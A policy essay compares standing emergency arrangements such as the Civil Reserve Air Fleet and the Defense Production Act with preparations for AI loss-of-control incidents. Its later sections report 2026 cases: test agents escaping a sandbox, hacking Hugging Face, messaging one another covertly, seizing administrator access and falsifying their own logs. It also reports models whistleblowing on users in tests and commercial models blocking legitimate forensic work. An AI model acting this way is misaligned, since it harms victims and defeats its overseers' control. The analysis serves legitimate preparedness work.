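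In the United States, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered an end to $5.1 billion of contracts with Accenture, Deloitte, Booz Allen Hamilton and other firms in April 2025, saying that the department's own staff could do the work more efficiently. But the federal civil service lost more than 200,000 people that year, so many agencies had fewer staff to take over from contractors. In December the administration announced a US Tech Force of about 1,000 technologists on two-year terms. They will be government employees, but agencies will lose their skills when the terms end unless they can be persuaded to stay.

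## Arrangements made before an emergency

The US Department of Veterans Affairs hired McKinsey in a day, with no time to compare prices. A government that expects to need private help can settle the terms earlier, when a week's delay does almost no harm and it can turn down a bad offer. The US military has done this with airlines since 1951.

### What airlines pledge

The armed forces own enough transport aircraft for peacetime, but too few to move an army overseas in a few weeks. At the start of the Korean War they lost time negotiating contracts with airlines. In December 1951 the government set up the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, a list of commercial aircraft that the military can call up.

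Airlines join the Civil Reserve Air Fleet voluntarily. To join its international part, an airline must pledge 40 percent of its suitable aircraft and keep four complete crews for each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Afghanistan Evacuation* (2021). The crews must be US citizens, and pilots who also serve in the military reserves don't count, because the military may need them elsewhere. The military decides where a called-up aircraft goes, but the airline still flies and maintains it.

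Airlines receive nothing for the pledge itself, but only members may bid for the military's ordinary air transport business, and those that pledge more may bid for a larger share. That business was worth $1.28 billion in 2002, up from $572 million the year before, according to GAO's *Military Readiness* (2002). The military pays for flights at rates fixed in advance, based on the airlines' average costs plus a return, so an airline can't raise its price when a war starts.

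The military can call up the fleet in three stages, and each includes the aircraft from the stage before.

| Stage | Purpose | Time to respond | Aircraft pledged, October 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Regional crisis or disaster relief | 24 hours | 78 |
| II | Major war | 24 hours | 291 |
| III | Several wars or national mobilisation | 48 hours | 927 |

By 2024 the fleet had shrunk to about 441 aircraft from 27 airlines, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Still Delivering … After All These Years* (2024). On a normal day, member airlines carry more than 90 percent of the military's passengers and 40 percent of its cargo, so they already do much of the work they would do in a war.

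### The activations of 1990, 2003 and 2021

In *Emergency Airlift* (1986), GAO doubted that the airlines' emergency fleet would be ready, because the military had barely tested it and had given the airlines so little planning information that they could hardly prepare.

The first real test came in August 1990, when the military called up 17 passenger jets and 21 freighters after Iraq invaded Kuwait. In January 1991, as the war began, it activated the second stage, which raised the total to as many as 77 passenger jets and 39 freighters. Airlines also volunteered other aircraft. By May 1991 commercial aircraft had flown more than 5,000 missions, carrying over 60 percent of the troops and a quarter of the cargo that went by air.

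The airlines had the aircraft and crews, but the airlift ran into other problems. The government's liability insurance had gaps, which complicated the first flights. Some airlines had never carried hazardous cargo, and few airports would accept it. The military's computers often lacked current information about commercial flights, so ground crews sometimes built pallets of the wrong size. Airliners flew into Saudi Arabia, within range of Iraqi missiles, without secure communications to military commanders. The military could not call up the fleet's hospital aircraft without declaring the third stage. It later moved those aircraft to the second stage and set up an automatic data link with the airlines.

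A realistic exercise might have revealed most of these problems. The insurance gap was harder, because closing it completely needed legislation.

In February 2003, before the invasion of Iraq, the US military ordered 22 airlines to make 78 aircraft available, according to StrategyPage's *Air Transportation* (2003). These 47 passenger aircraft and 31 freighters made up the entire first stage of the Civil Reserve Air Fleet. Air travel had slumped after the attacks of September 2001, so airlines had spare aircraft and found it easier to volunteer.

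The third activation was much smaller. On 22 August 2021, during the evacuation of Afghanistan, the Defense Secretary called up 18 aircraft from six airlines. They carried evacuees onward from bases in safer countries, freeing military aircraft for the dangerous flights in and out of Kabul. Afterwards the military asked whether the fleet needed an overhaul, and a 2023 study concluded that it did not.

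The military now tries to avoid activations because they disrupt the airlines' business. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the military gave the airlines classified briefings on the dangers and asked for volunteers. Five companies agreed, and by 2024 five or six freighters were landing in Poland on a typical day. The military did the same for Israel after the attacks of October 2023. It may find volunteers more easily because the airlines know it can call up their aircraft anyway.

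### Why airlines stay in

An airline has a financial reason to join if

R > qC

where R is its yearly profit from the military's peacetime business, q is the chance of an activation in a given year, and C is what an activation would cost it, such as customers who switch to a rival, after subtracting what the government pays. The military has activated the fleet three times in 75 years, so q is about 0.04. If an activation would cost an airline $50 million, the expected cost is $2 million a year, and any larger profit from military business makes membership worthwhile.

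GAO found in 2002 that some airlines that had pledged aircraft to the military for emergencies were getting almost no peacetime business in return. The military preferred Boeing 747s for cargo, and they flew 94 percent of its 946 commercial cargo missions in the first ten months of that fiscal year. But 747s made up only 38 percent of the large freighters that airlines had pledged, and some major participants without 747s said they might pledge fewer aircraft or leave the program. More than 40 percent of recent flights had not filled the aircraft, so GAO suggested that the military study using smaller freighters, which would spread the business among more airlines.

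The military could have lost some of those airlines and still had enough aircraft for its largest war plan, which needed the equivalent of 120 large freighters. Members had pledged 227. One airline without 747s held 41 percent of the points that the military awarded for pledged cargo aircraft. If it had left, the fleet would still have had roughly 134. That airline could not have demanded much to stay, but its departure would have made the next airline's threat to leave far more serious.

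### The Defense Production Act

The air fleet operates under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives the President wide powers over industry for national defence. The Act defines national defence to include homeland security and responses to natural disasters. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the Act and a bill to revise it.

**Priority orders.** Under the Defense Production Act, the President can make a company accept a government order and fill it before its other orders. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Trump and Biden administrations used this power for vaccine contracts, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used the Act to buy and allocate scarce medical supplies. A priority order does not add capacity, so a supplier already working at full capacity can fill it only by making other customers wait. FEMA admitted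 that it may not have had enough trained staff to manage its use of the Act, which may have confused other agencies.

The government can also use loans, loan guarantees, subsidies and promises to buy to expand production, but this works slowly. Congress provided $1 billion in March 2020 and another $10 billion for the pandemic a year later, when Americans were already receiving vaccines. The Pentagon spent much of the first $1 billion on struggling defence contractors instead of medical supplies. Critics in Congress said the money was not meant for that.

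The President can require any person or company to supply information needed to carry out the Act, and must usually keep it confidential. If officials know what to ask for, this power could reduce the kind of information gap they faced at Macondo. The maximum fine for refusing is $10,000, which is trivial for a large firm, though the law also allows up to a year in prison. The bill would raise the maximum fine to $100,000.

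In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to require the developers of the most powerful AI models to report on their training and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in 2025.

Rival companies that share information about stocks, customers and production plans risk breaking antitrust law. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can supervise a voluntary agreement among them, and companies that act within its terms gain a defence against antitrust claims. The Attorney General must first find that an arrangement less harmful to competition would not achieve the same purpose.

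FEMA's agreement on medical supplies took effect in August 2020, about five months after the President declared a national emergency. It let manufacturers and distributors share information and plan together under FEMA's supervision. In April, the Justice Department had told the largest medical distributors by letter that it did not intend to challenge their cooperation with the government. This letter probably helped more in the worst weeks of the shortage than the formal agreement did. If FEMA had negotiated the agreement before the pandemic, companies could have started sharing information in March.

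The Act lets the government recruit a National Defense Executive Reserve of people from industry who train in advance and work for the government in an emergency. Agencies do not appear to have called on it in 2020. Trained reservists might have handled procurement rules better than the consultants on the federal supply task force did. The 2026 bill would open the reserve to "private persons with unique expertise" but does not define the phrase.

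An executive on loan has the same conflicts of interest as the former Goldman bankers at the Treasury, and perhaps worse ones, because he expects to return to his company. But if he belongs to a standing reserve, officials have time before an emergency to examine his investments and decide which matters he should avoid. In September 2008 the New York Fed had to grant its conflict waivers within days.

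### The Act's expiry and renewal

Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it, and Congress has done so at least 53 times since 1950. In October 2025 it let the powers lapse, and in November it renewed them only until 30 January 2026. In December 2025 it extended them to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

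During the lapse, agencies could not add priority ratings to new or existing contracts, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. They could arguably still place priority orders under contracts that already had ratings. The section on voluntary agreements never expires, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), so companies already cooperating kept their antitrust defence.

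In August 2026 the Senate's draft of a temporary spending law moved the Defense Production Act's expiry date to 11 December (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). The President signed the spending law in early September (GovCon Wire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*). The administration was still using the Act in October, this time to increase fuel production (CBS News, *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*).

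The revision bill would extend the Act to 2031. A House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. The House bill would let the President issue priority orders only after a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. This limit would guard against overuse, but it could also delay orders in a crisis that officials are slow to recognise.

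Short extensions weaken the Defense Production Act as a standing arrangement. A company deciding whether to build a production line, or train its staff for the reserve, would want to know that the Act will still be in force in two years. Congress created a committee in 2009 to coordinate the Act's use across government, but the committee has never had the executive director the law called for.

### The Marine Well Containment Company

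The oil industry made its own arrangements for future leaks after the Macondo blowout. In July 2010 ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell announced that they would spend $1 billion on a joint system for containing deepwater leaks. They set up the Marine Well Containment Company to run it, and BP later joined. The company keeps capping stacks on the Gulf coast, and equipment for carrying oil from a leaking well to ships on the surface.

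The oil industry had good reasons to prepare containment equipment in advance. The Macondo spill had led the government to halt deepwater drilling, and the government then required companies to show, before drilling, that they could get such equipment. A company could meet that requirement by joining the Marine Well Containment Company or by using a rival group led by Helix, whose ship had worked at Macondo. Permission to drill was the equivalent of the air fleet's peacetime reward, and it cost taxpayers nothing.

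In July 2012 regulators made Shell and the containment company rehearse sealing a deepwater well. Crews lowered a capping stack through nearly 7,000 feet of water and locked it onto a dummy wellhead. At Macondo, BP and the government had designed, built and argued over their stack while the oil was flowing.

The government still owns no equipment that could close a deepwater well, so it depends on the industry, though no longer only on the company that caused the spill. The industry's equipment suits a leak like the one in 2010, but a different failure, such as oil escaping through the sea floor, could be much harder to contain.

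### When advance arrangements fail

The air fleet and the containment company work well largely because somebody could describe the job beforehand. An airline knows how to fly soldiers to Germany, and engineers know what a capping stack must do. Companies can also practise the work, and the reward for taking part outweighs the burden. If one airline drops out, another can usually replace it.

The United States tried to prepare for a shortage of ventilators, the machines that help patients breathe. In 2019 Philips agreed to supply the national stockpile with 10,000 simple ventilators at about $3,300 each. The agreement did not give the government the right to faster delivery in an emergency, and none of the ventilators had arrived when the pandemic began. In April 2020 the government agreed to buy 43,000 Philips ventilators of another model for about $15,000 each. A House subcommittee called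 the two models functionally identical. Philips denied raising its prices because of the crisis.

President Trump also invoked the Defense Production Act on 27 March to make General Motors accept an order for ventilators. General Motors was already working with Ventec, a small manufacturer, and delivered 30,000 by about the end of August. Most of them came after the spring peak, when doctors were relying less on ventilators. The government cancelled the rest of the Philips order that summer. In March nobody knew how many ventilators the country would need, and an advance contract would not have removed that uncertainty.

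Mask makers had no peacetime reward for keeping emergency capacity. Prestige Ameritech, a Texas company, expanded its factory during the 2009 flu pandemic and almost failed when hospitals went back to cheaper imported masks. In January 2020 its co-owner offered to restart idle production lines for the government, which did not accept. The government had paid to keep the Baltimore vaccine plant available, but the plant still lacked enough trained staff when the COVID-19 pandemic began.

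A retainer can keep a factory available, but it doesn't keep the workers in practice as regular orders do. An airline that flies soldiers every week needs little preparation to fly more. A government that wants mask factories in reserve would probably do better to buy some of its hospitals' ordinary masks from them, even at a higher price.

### Advance arrangements for AI

AI emergencies fit the air fleet model only in part, because officials cannot list in advance everything they might need. An AI agent breaking into computer networks would need a different response from a criminal copying a model's weights to design attacks. But some needs would come up in most cases. A developer could pledge to cut off a customer or an agent within an hour, preserve the logs, make engineers available at night and lend computing power. Officials could write these pledges into a contract now, just as the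 military contracts for aircraft and crews without knowing where the next war will be.

It is much harder for a developer to promise to explain why its system behaved as it did. Even the developer may not know, just as BP did not know how much oil was flowing. A contract can require the developer to share what it finds, but it can't guarantee that the developer will find the cause.

Rehearsing an emergency is easier in some ways for AI developers than it was for airlines or oil companies, since nobody has to send a ship or an aircraft. A regulator could tell a developer, without notice, to shut down a test agent and hand over its records, and then time the response. But developers replace their models every few months and change the surrounding software more often. A drill that worked in January may be a poor guide to the system running in June, so drills would have to be frequent. They should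 also cover legal and practical details, such as who may see customers' data, because insurance and cargo rules caused much of the trouble in 1990.

The peacetime reward is harder to arrange. If a developer would lose $500 million for each day that it shut down its main model, and the government expected to need a three-day shutdown once every five years, the pledge would cost the developer an average of $300 million a year. At a 10 percent profit on government work, the developer would need $3 billion of such work each year to make the pledge worthwhile. A much narrower pledge, to stop one agent or one group of accounts, would cost far less, and a government might get it in exchange for an ordinary contract. The government could also offer threat intelligence, as the military does for airlines, or protection from lawsuits when a company follows its instructions.

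A government could instead make the pledge a condition of selling powerful models, as the United States did with deepwater drilling. This would avoid a bidding war, and a developer that wanted to leave would have to give up its market. But the Gulf rules came after a disaster that had already stopped drilling. Governments may struggle to impose such a condition before a comparable AI disaster, especially when they want their own companies to stay ahead of foreign rivals.

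Even a willing developer may disagree with the government about what it has agreed to, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon over the uses of its models. Airlines carrying troops rarely have to decide whether they approve of each flight, but AI companies have their own rules about military and surveillance work. An emergency agreement would therefore need to settle which tasks a developer may refuse.

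The greatest difference from the air fleet is that AI companies cannot fully replace one another. If an airline refuses to fly, the military can call another, but if a developer refuses to explain its model, its competitors do not have the weights, the logs or the staff who trained it. Competitors could still lend computing power, use their own models to find and fix the software flaws that an attack exploits, and assess the developer's explanation, much as Exxon and Shell pointed out risks at Macondo that BP had missed.

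A voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act could let companies do this without fear of antitrust claims, and that part of the Act does not expire. The agreement would need rules to protect trade secrets, and companies might still hold back for fear of liability, as one industry participant suspected in 2010. The proposed AI reserve corps would help with staffing if it drew trained engineers from several companies, but those engineers would still need the affected developer to give them access.

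## What only the developer holds in an AI emergency

In an AI emergency, somebody has to notice a problem, trace it to a model, find out how far it has spread, stop it, repair the damage and decide when the system can run again. Other firms could help with some of these stages, but a government would have to rely on the developer for others.

### The parts of an AI system

A developer trains an AI model by adjusting its weights, which are billions of numbers, until it does its tasks well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models secret and let customers use those models over the internet. An internal model is one that the developer uses but has not released.

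An AI agent is a model that takes actions on computer systems over many steps with little human direction. It might spend hours writing a program, running it and fixing the errors. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can break into a network. Safeguards are controls on a model in use, such as a second program that blocks requests for help with a cyberattack. Developers commonly turn safeguards off during cybersecurity evaluations.

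Logs are records of what users asked a model, what it wrote and which commands it ran. They may include its written reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before it answers or acts.

| Stage | What responders need | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem | Monitoring of what agents are doing | The developer, for its own service; victims, for their own networks |
| Trace it to a model | Logs, customer accounts, knowledge of unreleased models | The developer |
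| Find how far it has spread | All the relevant logs, and AI strong enough to read them | The developer has the logs; rivals have comparable AI |
| Stop it | The ability to close accounts, shut down a model or cut off its computers | The developer; the cloud company or whoever else runs the computers |
| Repair the damage | Access to the damaged systems; to correct the model, its weights, training records and staff | Victims and security firms for the systems; the developer for the model |
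| Decide when to resume | Tests of the corrected model, and records of how it behaved before | The developer, and any outside testers it lets in |

### Noticing the problem

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the nonprofit research institute RAND, covers cases in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system. It found that early warning relies on developers' own evaluations before release and monitoring afterwards, and that independent testers check little of this work. A model may also behave differently in a test than in use.

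New rules mostly keep this arrangement. California's 2025 AI law and the European Union's code of practice oblige developers to assess and reduce the risk of losing control of their models, as Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) note. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) goes further and proposes that developers announce which dangerous abilities they test for and what security measures each result would trigger, then repeat the tests at set intervals. The tests could warn of a dangerous new ability but would not reveal that a particular agent had escaped. The company running them would also have to pay for any security measures they triggered.

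Companies can also lose by being candid. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes what happened when Anthropic disclosed a problem with its model Claude Opus 4. In tests that encouraged it to take initiative, the model often tried to contact the police or journalists about users' serious misconduct. Anthropic was criticized, although other companies' leading models later turned out to do the same thing sometimes. A company that had not run the tests would have had nothing to disclose and could have avoided the criticism.

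A victim may notice an intrusion first, as the AI company Hugging Face did in July 2026 when it found an agent inside its systems. But Hugging Face uses AI to defend its network. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) warns that a similar intrusion could easily have done more damage at an organisation with weaker defences.

### Tracing it to a model

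Suppose a hospital discovers that an intruder has been copying patient records. The hospital's network records show the intruder's commands and the addresses they came from, but an AI agent can work through rented or hijacked servers, so the addresses may not identify who is responsible. An AI developer could search its own logs for the same commands at the same times. If it found them, it would also have the customer's account and the agent's instructions and written reasoning.

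Without the agent's instructions, investigators could not easily tell whether it misunderstood its task or knowingly worked around its operators. The answer affects what they should do next. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) recommends automatic cut-offs when a loss of control is accidental and graduated escalation when it is adversarial.

Tracing is harder still if the agent runs on an internal model. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's most capable model as of 15 July 2026 was Model 2, which it used only internally. Investigators can run a public model and compare its behavior with an attacker's, but they would have had no sample of Model 2's behavior to compare. If no developer came forward, a government would have to ask each one to search for the agent, and a company that reported finding nothing might have missed it.

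### Reading the logs

Anthropic's own search in the summer of 2026 illustrates the work involved. The company checked about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations for cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems, and found three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, the company discovered that its search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from January.

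Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found no further incident of similar or worse severity.

People could not have reviewed all 9.2 million transcripts in time. At five minutes each, the work would have taken about 770,000 hours, or between four and five months for a thousand reviewers. The records of an agent that works for days take far longer to read, so responders may need AI about as capable as the agent they are investigating.

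When Claude checks Claude, the reviewing model may share the blind spots of the model under review. A rival company's model would be a useful second reviewer, but the developer would have to hand over transcripts full of its own secrets and perhaps its customers' data.

An agent's written reasoning can be the best evidence of why it acted, but training can make that reasoning unreliable. If a developer rewards reasoning that looks good, a model may learn to write acceptable reasoning whatever it is about to do. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticises Anthropic for exposing its models' reasoning to this kind of pressure. Investigators would need the training records to know how far to trust what a particular model had written.

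### Stopping the system

If the agent runs on the developer's service, the developer can close the account or shut down the model. The company that rents out the computers could also stop the agent, but more crudely, perhaps cutting off other customers too. Egan and colleagues report that the private sector owns almost 94 percent of the computing power in the United States, so a government would usually need a firm to act.

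Closing an account doesn't stop an agent that has already moved elsewhere. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw written reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses whether agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it very hard to shut down. It expected that to change substantially within months, and developers have built stronger models since.

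Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. They also found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) offers a scale on which Level 0 is normal operation and Level 5 is a fundamental breakdown of control. Officials could use it to agree on how serious an incident is, but they would need the developer's logs to rate one.

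In April and June 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology ran tabletop exercises in which participants talked through an invented crisis, a fast-moving loss of control at a leading AI company. The exercises showed that monitoring and response lagged well behind what current and near-future models could do. Tabletop exercises are good at exposing gaps in plans, but they cannot establish what a real agent would manage to do.

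### Repairing the model and deciding when to resume

The hospital's technicians and a security firm could restore its files without the developer's help, but correcting the model takes the weights, the training records and people who know how the developer built it. However, Egan and colleagues point out that even leading researchers cannot fully explain why a model produces a given output. A developer might retrain a model and stop seeing the bad behaviour in tests without learning what caused it.

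Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish test results, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on the tests. Officials deciding whether to let an AI system run again would have nothing like the reservoir model that a government scientist used to check BP's view of the Macondo well.

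METR's reviews of Anthropic show how far outsiders can currently check a developer's judgement. In a report covering February 2026, Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* disagreed that the report adequately supported this claim. Anthropic had based its judgement of what its models could do mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

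In an October review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's August report. Anthropic had argued that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk.

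Jurkovic and colleagues based their judgement partly on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so anyone who read only the public version would probably have overestimated the monitoring. Their review, which they described as relatively lightweight, relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

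Access has improved since. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team has, according to a Japanese news report by Akinai (2026). In November, after an assessment with much fuller access, METR again accepted in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

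The public cannot check that reasoning. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions.

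METR also depends on the companies' goodwill. In its pilot with four developers, any of them could withdraw without the public knowing. METR acknowledged sometimes leaving out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment. It stands by its conclusions. But a government that relied on such a group in an emergency would need to give it a right of access that the developer could not withdraw.

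### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, which lets outsiders run, probe and retrain the models without asking anyone. Outsiders then depend much less on the developer to study a model, though the weights alone do not explain its behaviour, and outsiders may still lack the training records.

But nobody can recall a published model, because people keep copies on their own computers. They can also remove the safeguards. The developer doesn't have the logs either, since each user runs a separate copy. Somani and colleagues count this unmonitored use and modification among the obstacles to early warning. If the hospital's intruder were running on such a model, investigators would have to find the computers it was using, and the wider response would mostly involve fixing the software flaws that other copies could exploit.

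### Could other firms take the developer's place?

A government may depend less on any one developer than the stages above suggest, because several companies train models of similar strength. Egan and colleagues note that once a leading model shows an ability, foreign, cheaper or openly downloadable models reliably gain it soon after. Officials could therefore study a new kind of attack with a rival's model and engineers. Cloud companies also control many of the computers that run the models.

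Also, someone other than the developer sometimes runs the agent. In the summer of 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on misbehaviour by agents in its own tests. The Institute for Security and Technology judged its report the most comprehensive of the recent disclosures.

These are good reasons to think that a government could replace a developer's general skills and computing power. The bargaining formula gives a rough estimate of how much the developer's help is worth compared with a rival's. If an attack does $100 million of harm a day, and a rival's engineers need ten days to make sense of the logs while the developer's need one, the developer's help is worth up to $900 million. The developer is expensive to replace in this case, but still replaceable. If nobody outside the company has the logs, the rival's engineers would not know which account the agent had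 used or what it had been told to do. The wait would then have no clear end, and hiring more engineers would not shorten it.

A government that could get a developer's records quickly would have a choice of other firms to read them, but those firms might not be willing. Egan and colleagues mention that lawyers reportedly advised one leading developer against helping the government assess chemical, biological and nuclear risks, because doing so might create legal liability. The affected developer would also object, because the engineers best able to read its logs work for the competitors it most wants to keep them from.

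## The AI agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. Much like the hospital in the last section, Hugging Face's staff had records of what the intruder did on their systems but did not know who it belonged to.

### Who knew what, and when

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August is the fullest source for the dates. The intrusion was at its worst from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on the 13th and announced the attack three days later. It wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack, that it did not know which model was behind it, and that it had told law enforcement agencies. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that the FBI had heard about the attack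 before OpenAI noticed anything, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI | Officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Knew that an AI agent had attacked it, but not whose | Did not know of its own role | Had a report of an unknown attacker |
| 17 July | Heard from OpenAI as a customer | Asked whether the attack had affected its data | No known change |
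| 19 July | No known change | Found its agents attacking its own systems, but saw no link to Hugging Face | No known change |
| 20 July | Learned that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible | Found the link and told Hugging Face | No public sign that anyone had told them |
| 21 July | Responded to OpenAI's announcement | Announced its role | Could read the announcement |

The two companies made the connection through stolen login credentials. OpenAI found some that belonged to Hugging Face users and contacted the company so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, so it might eventually have traced the agents without help. But most of the activity came from an internal research model, so outsiders had nothing to compare it with.

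Accounts differ on the date of the first contact between the companies. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) puts it on 16 July. Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days* cites Reuters' sources as saying the companies did not communicate until the 20th. OpenAI's report lists two contacts, a customer's question on the 17th and the important one on the 20th, which may explain the disagreement.

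OpenAI (2026) wrote on 21 July that its security team had discovered the "anomalous activity internally". That is true of the attack on OpenAI's own systems, which the company noticed on 19 July, but it did not notice the attack on Hugging Face until a week after that attack ended.

Officials then had to rely on the two companies for the facts. The White House's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, was briefed on OpenAI's disclosure, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*. As of 24 July, neither company had made public the exact date of the attack, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The following week, while the government was depending on OpenAI for information, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington asking for a speedy rollout of its latest model.

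### The alerts OpenAI missed

OpenAI had several earlier warnings. In late May one of its teams saw an agent leaving messages for other agents and using the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the cybersecurity evaluation that later produced the attack, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. On 5 July, after an internal system had crashed, staff found that an unauthorised user had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt the system and resumed the tests on 7 July, and the next day the agents got back onto the internet.

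According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the 5 July incident did not realise that agents had been communicating, or what that meant. The warnings were inside the company but had not reached the people who could have connected them. BP, by contrast, had estimates of the oil flow far above the one it gave to officials. Nothing published suggests that OpenAI's leaders were hiding the Hugging Face attack before 20 July.

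Even with a right to demand everything OpenAI's leaders knew, officials would have heard nothing about Hugging Face until 20 July. They might have done better by reading the raw alerts, but OpenAI's own staff read those alerts and misjudged them.

OpenAI estimates that the system it now uses to monitor agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring after the breach, knowing what had happened.

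Stopping the agents also took time. OpenAI began shutting down the evaluation about five and a half hours after the alert of 19 July. By 23 July staff reported that they had stopped all work using that family of models, but on 29 July they found one more version still running. If an official had ordered the model shut down on 20 July, only OpenAI could have found all the copies.

### Commercial models refused to help

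Hugging Face needed AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events for its investigation. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face did not name the providers, but the strongest commercial models are American. It then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with published weights, on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days.

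Hugging Face had an alternative to commercial models only because a developer had published a strong model. It also had the staff and computers to run it, which a hospital might lack. The company advised others to test such a model before they need it, and said it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models.

Keeping the work in-house had another advantage. On 16 July nobody knew whose agents were responsible, so if the commercial providers had accepted the logs, Hugging Face might have sent its evidence to the company whose agents had attacked it.

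OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its program for cybersecurity defenders, which relaxes some safeguards. A government could arrange such access for its own investigators in advance at little cost. The providers would have to trust those investigators, and that trust is easier to establish before an attack than during one.

### The METR and Redwood inquiry

OpenAI invited two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study how its agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked on the inquiry and spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the same day as OpenAI's technical report.

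OpenAI set the study period as 26 June to 13 July. That left out the first unauthorised messages in May and the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems, which continued until 19 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a shorter period, 7 to 13 July. Nearly all the records the investigators read came from those days.

The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions for the inquiry, including which models took part, how the agents cooperated and whether they tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI asked for one of the seven, on whether the test's design had contributed. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had got into its systems and how well the company had investigated. The inquiry therefore did not cover why staff had let the test continue on 27 June.

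OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the broad scope and terms of the work. It limited direct quotes from the agents' raw reasoning to 30 extracts, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The investigators stated that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

Wijk and colleagues reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had attacked Hugging Face, did most of the reading. The researchers found that the model made errors that took them some time to catch, and that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They could not rule out that it had misled them.

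The investigators also could not fully trust the transcripts, because in about 7 percent of them an agent had falsified part of the record of its own actions. The falsifications they found were small and easy to spot, but they noted that better ones would have been harder to detect. They could not question the main model either, because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident. That was a sensible precaution, but it ruled out experiments on how the model would have behaved in other circumstances.

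METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. That is roughly $67,000 for each day on site. A similar government inquiry would need a comparable budget or free use of the models from the company.

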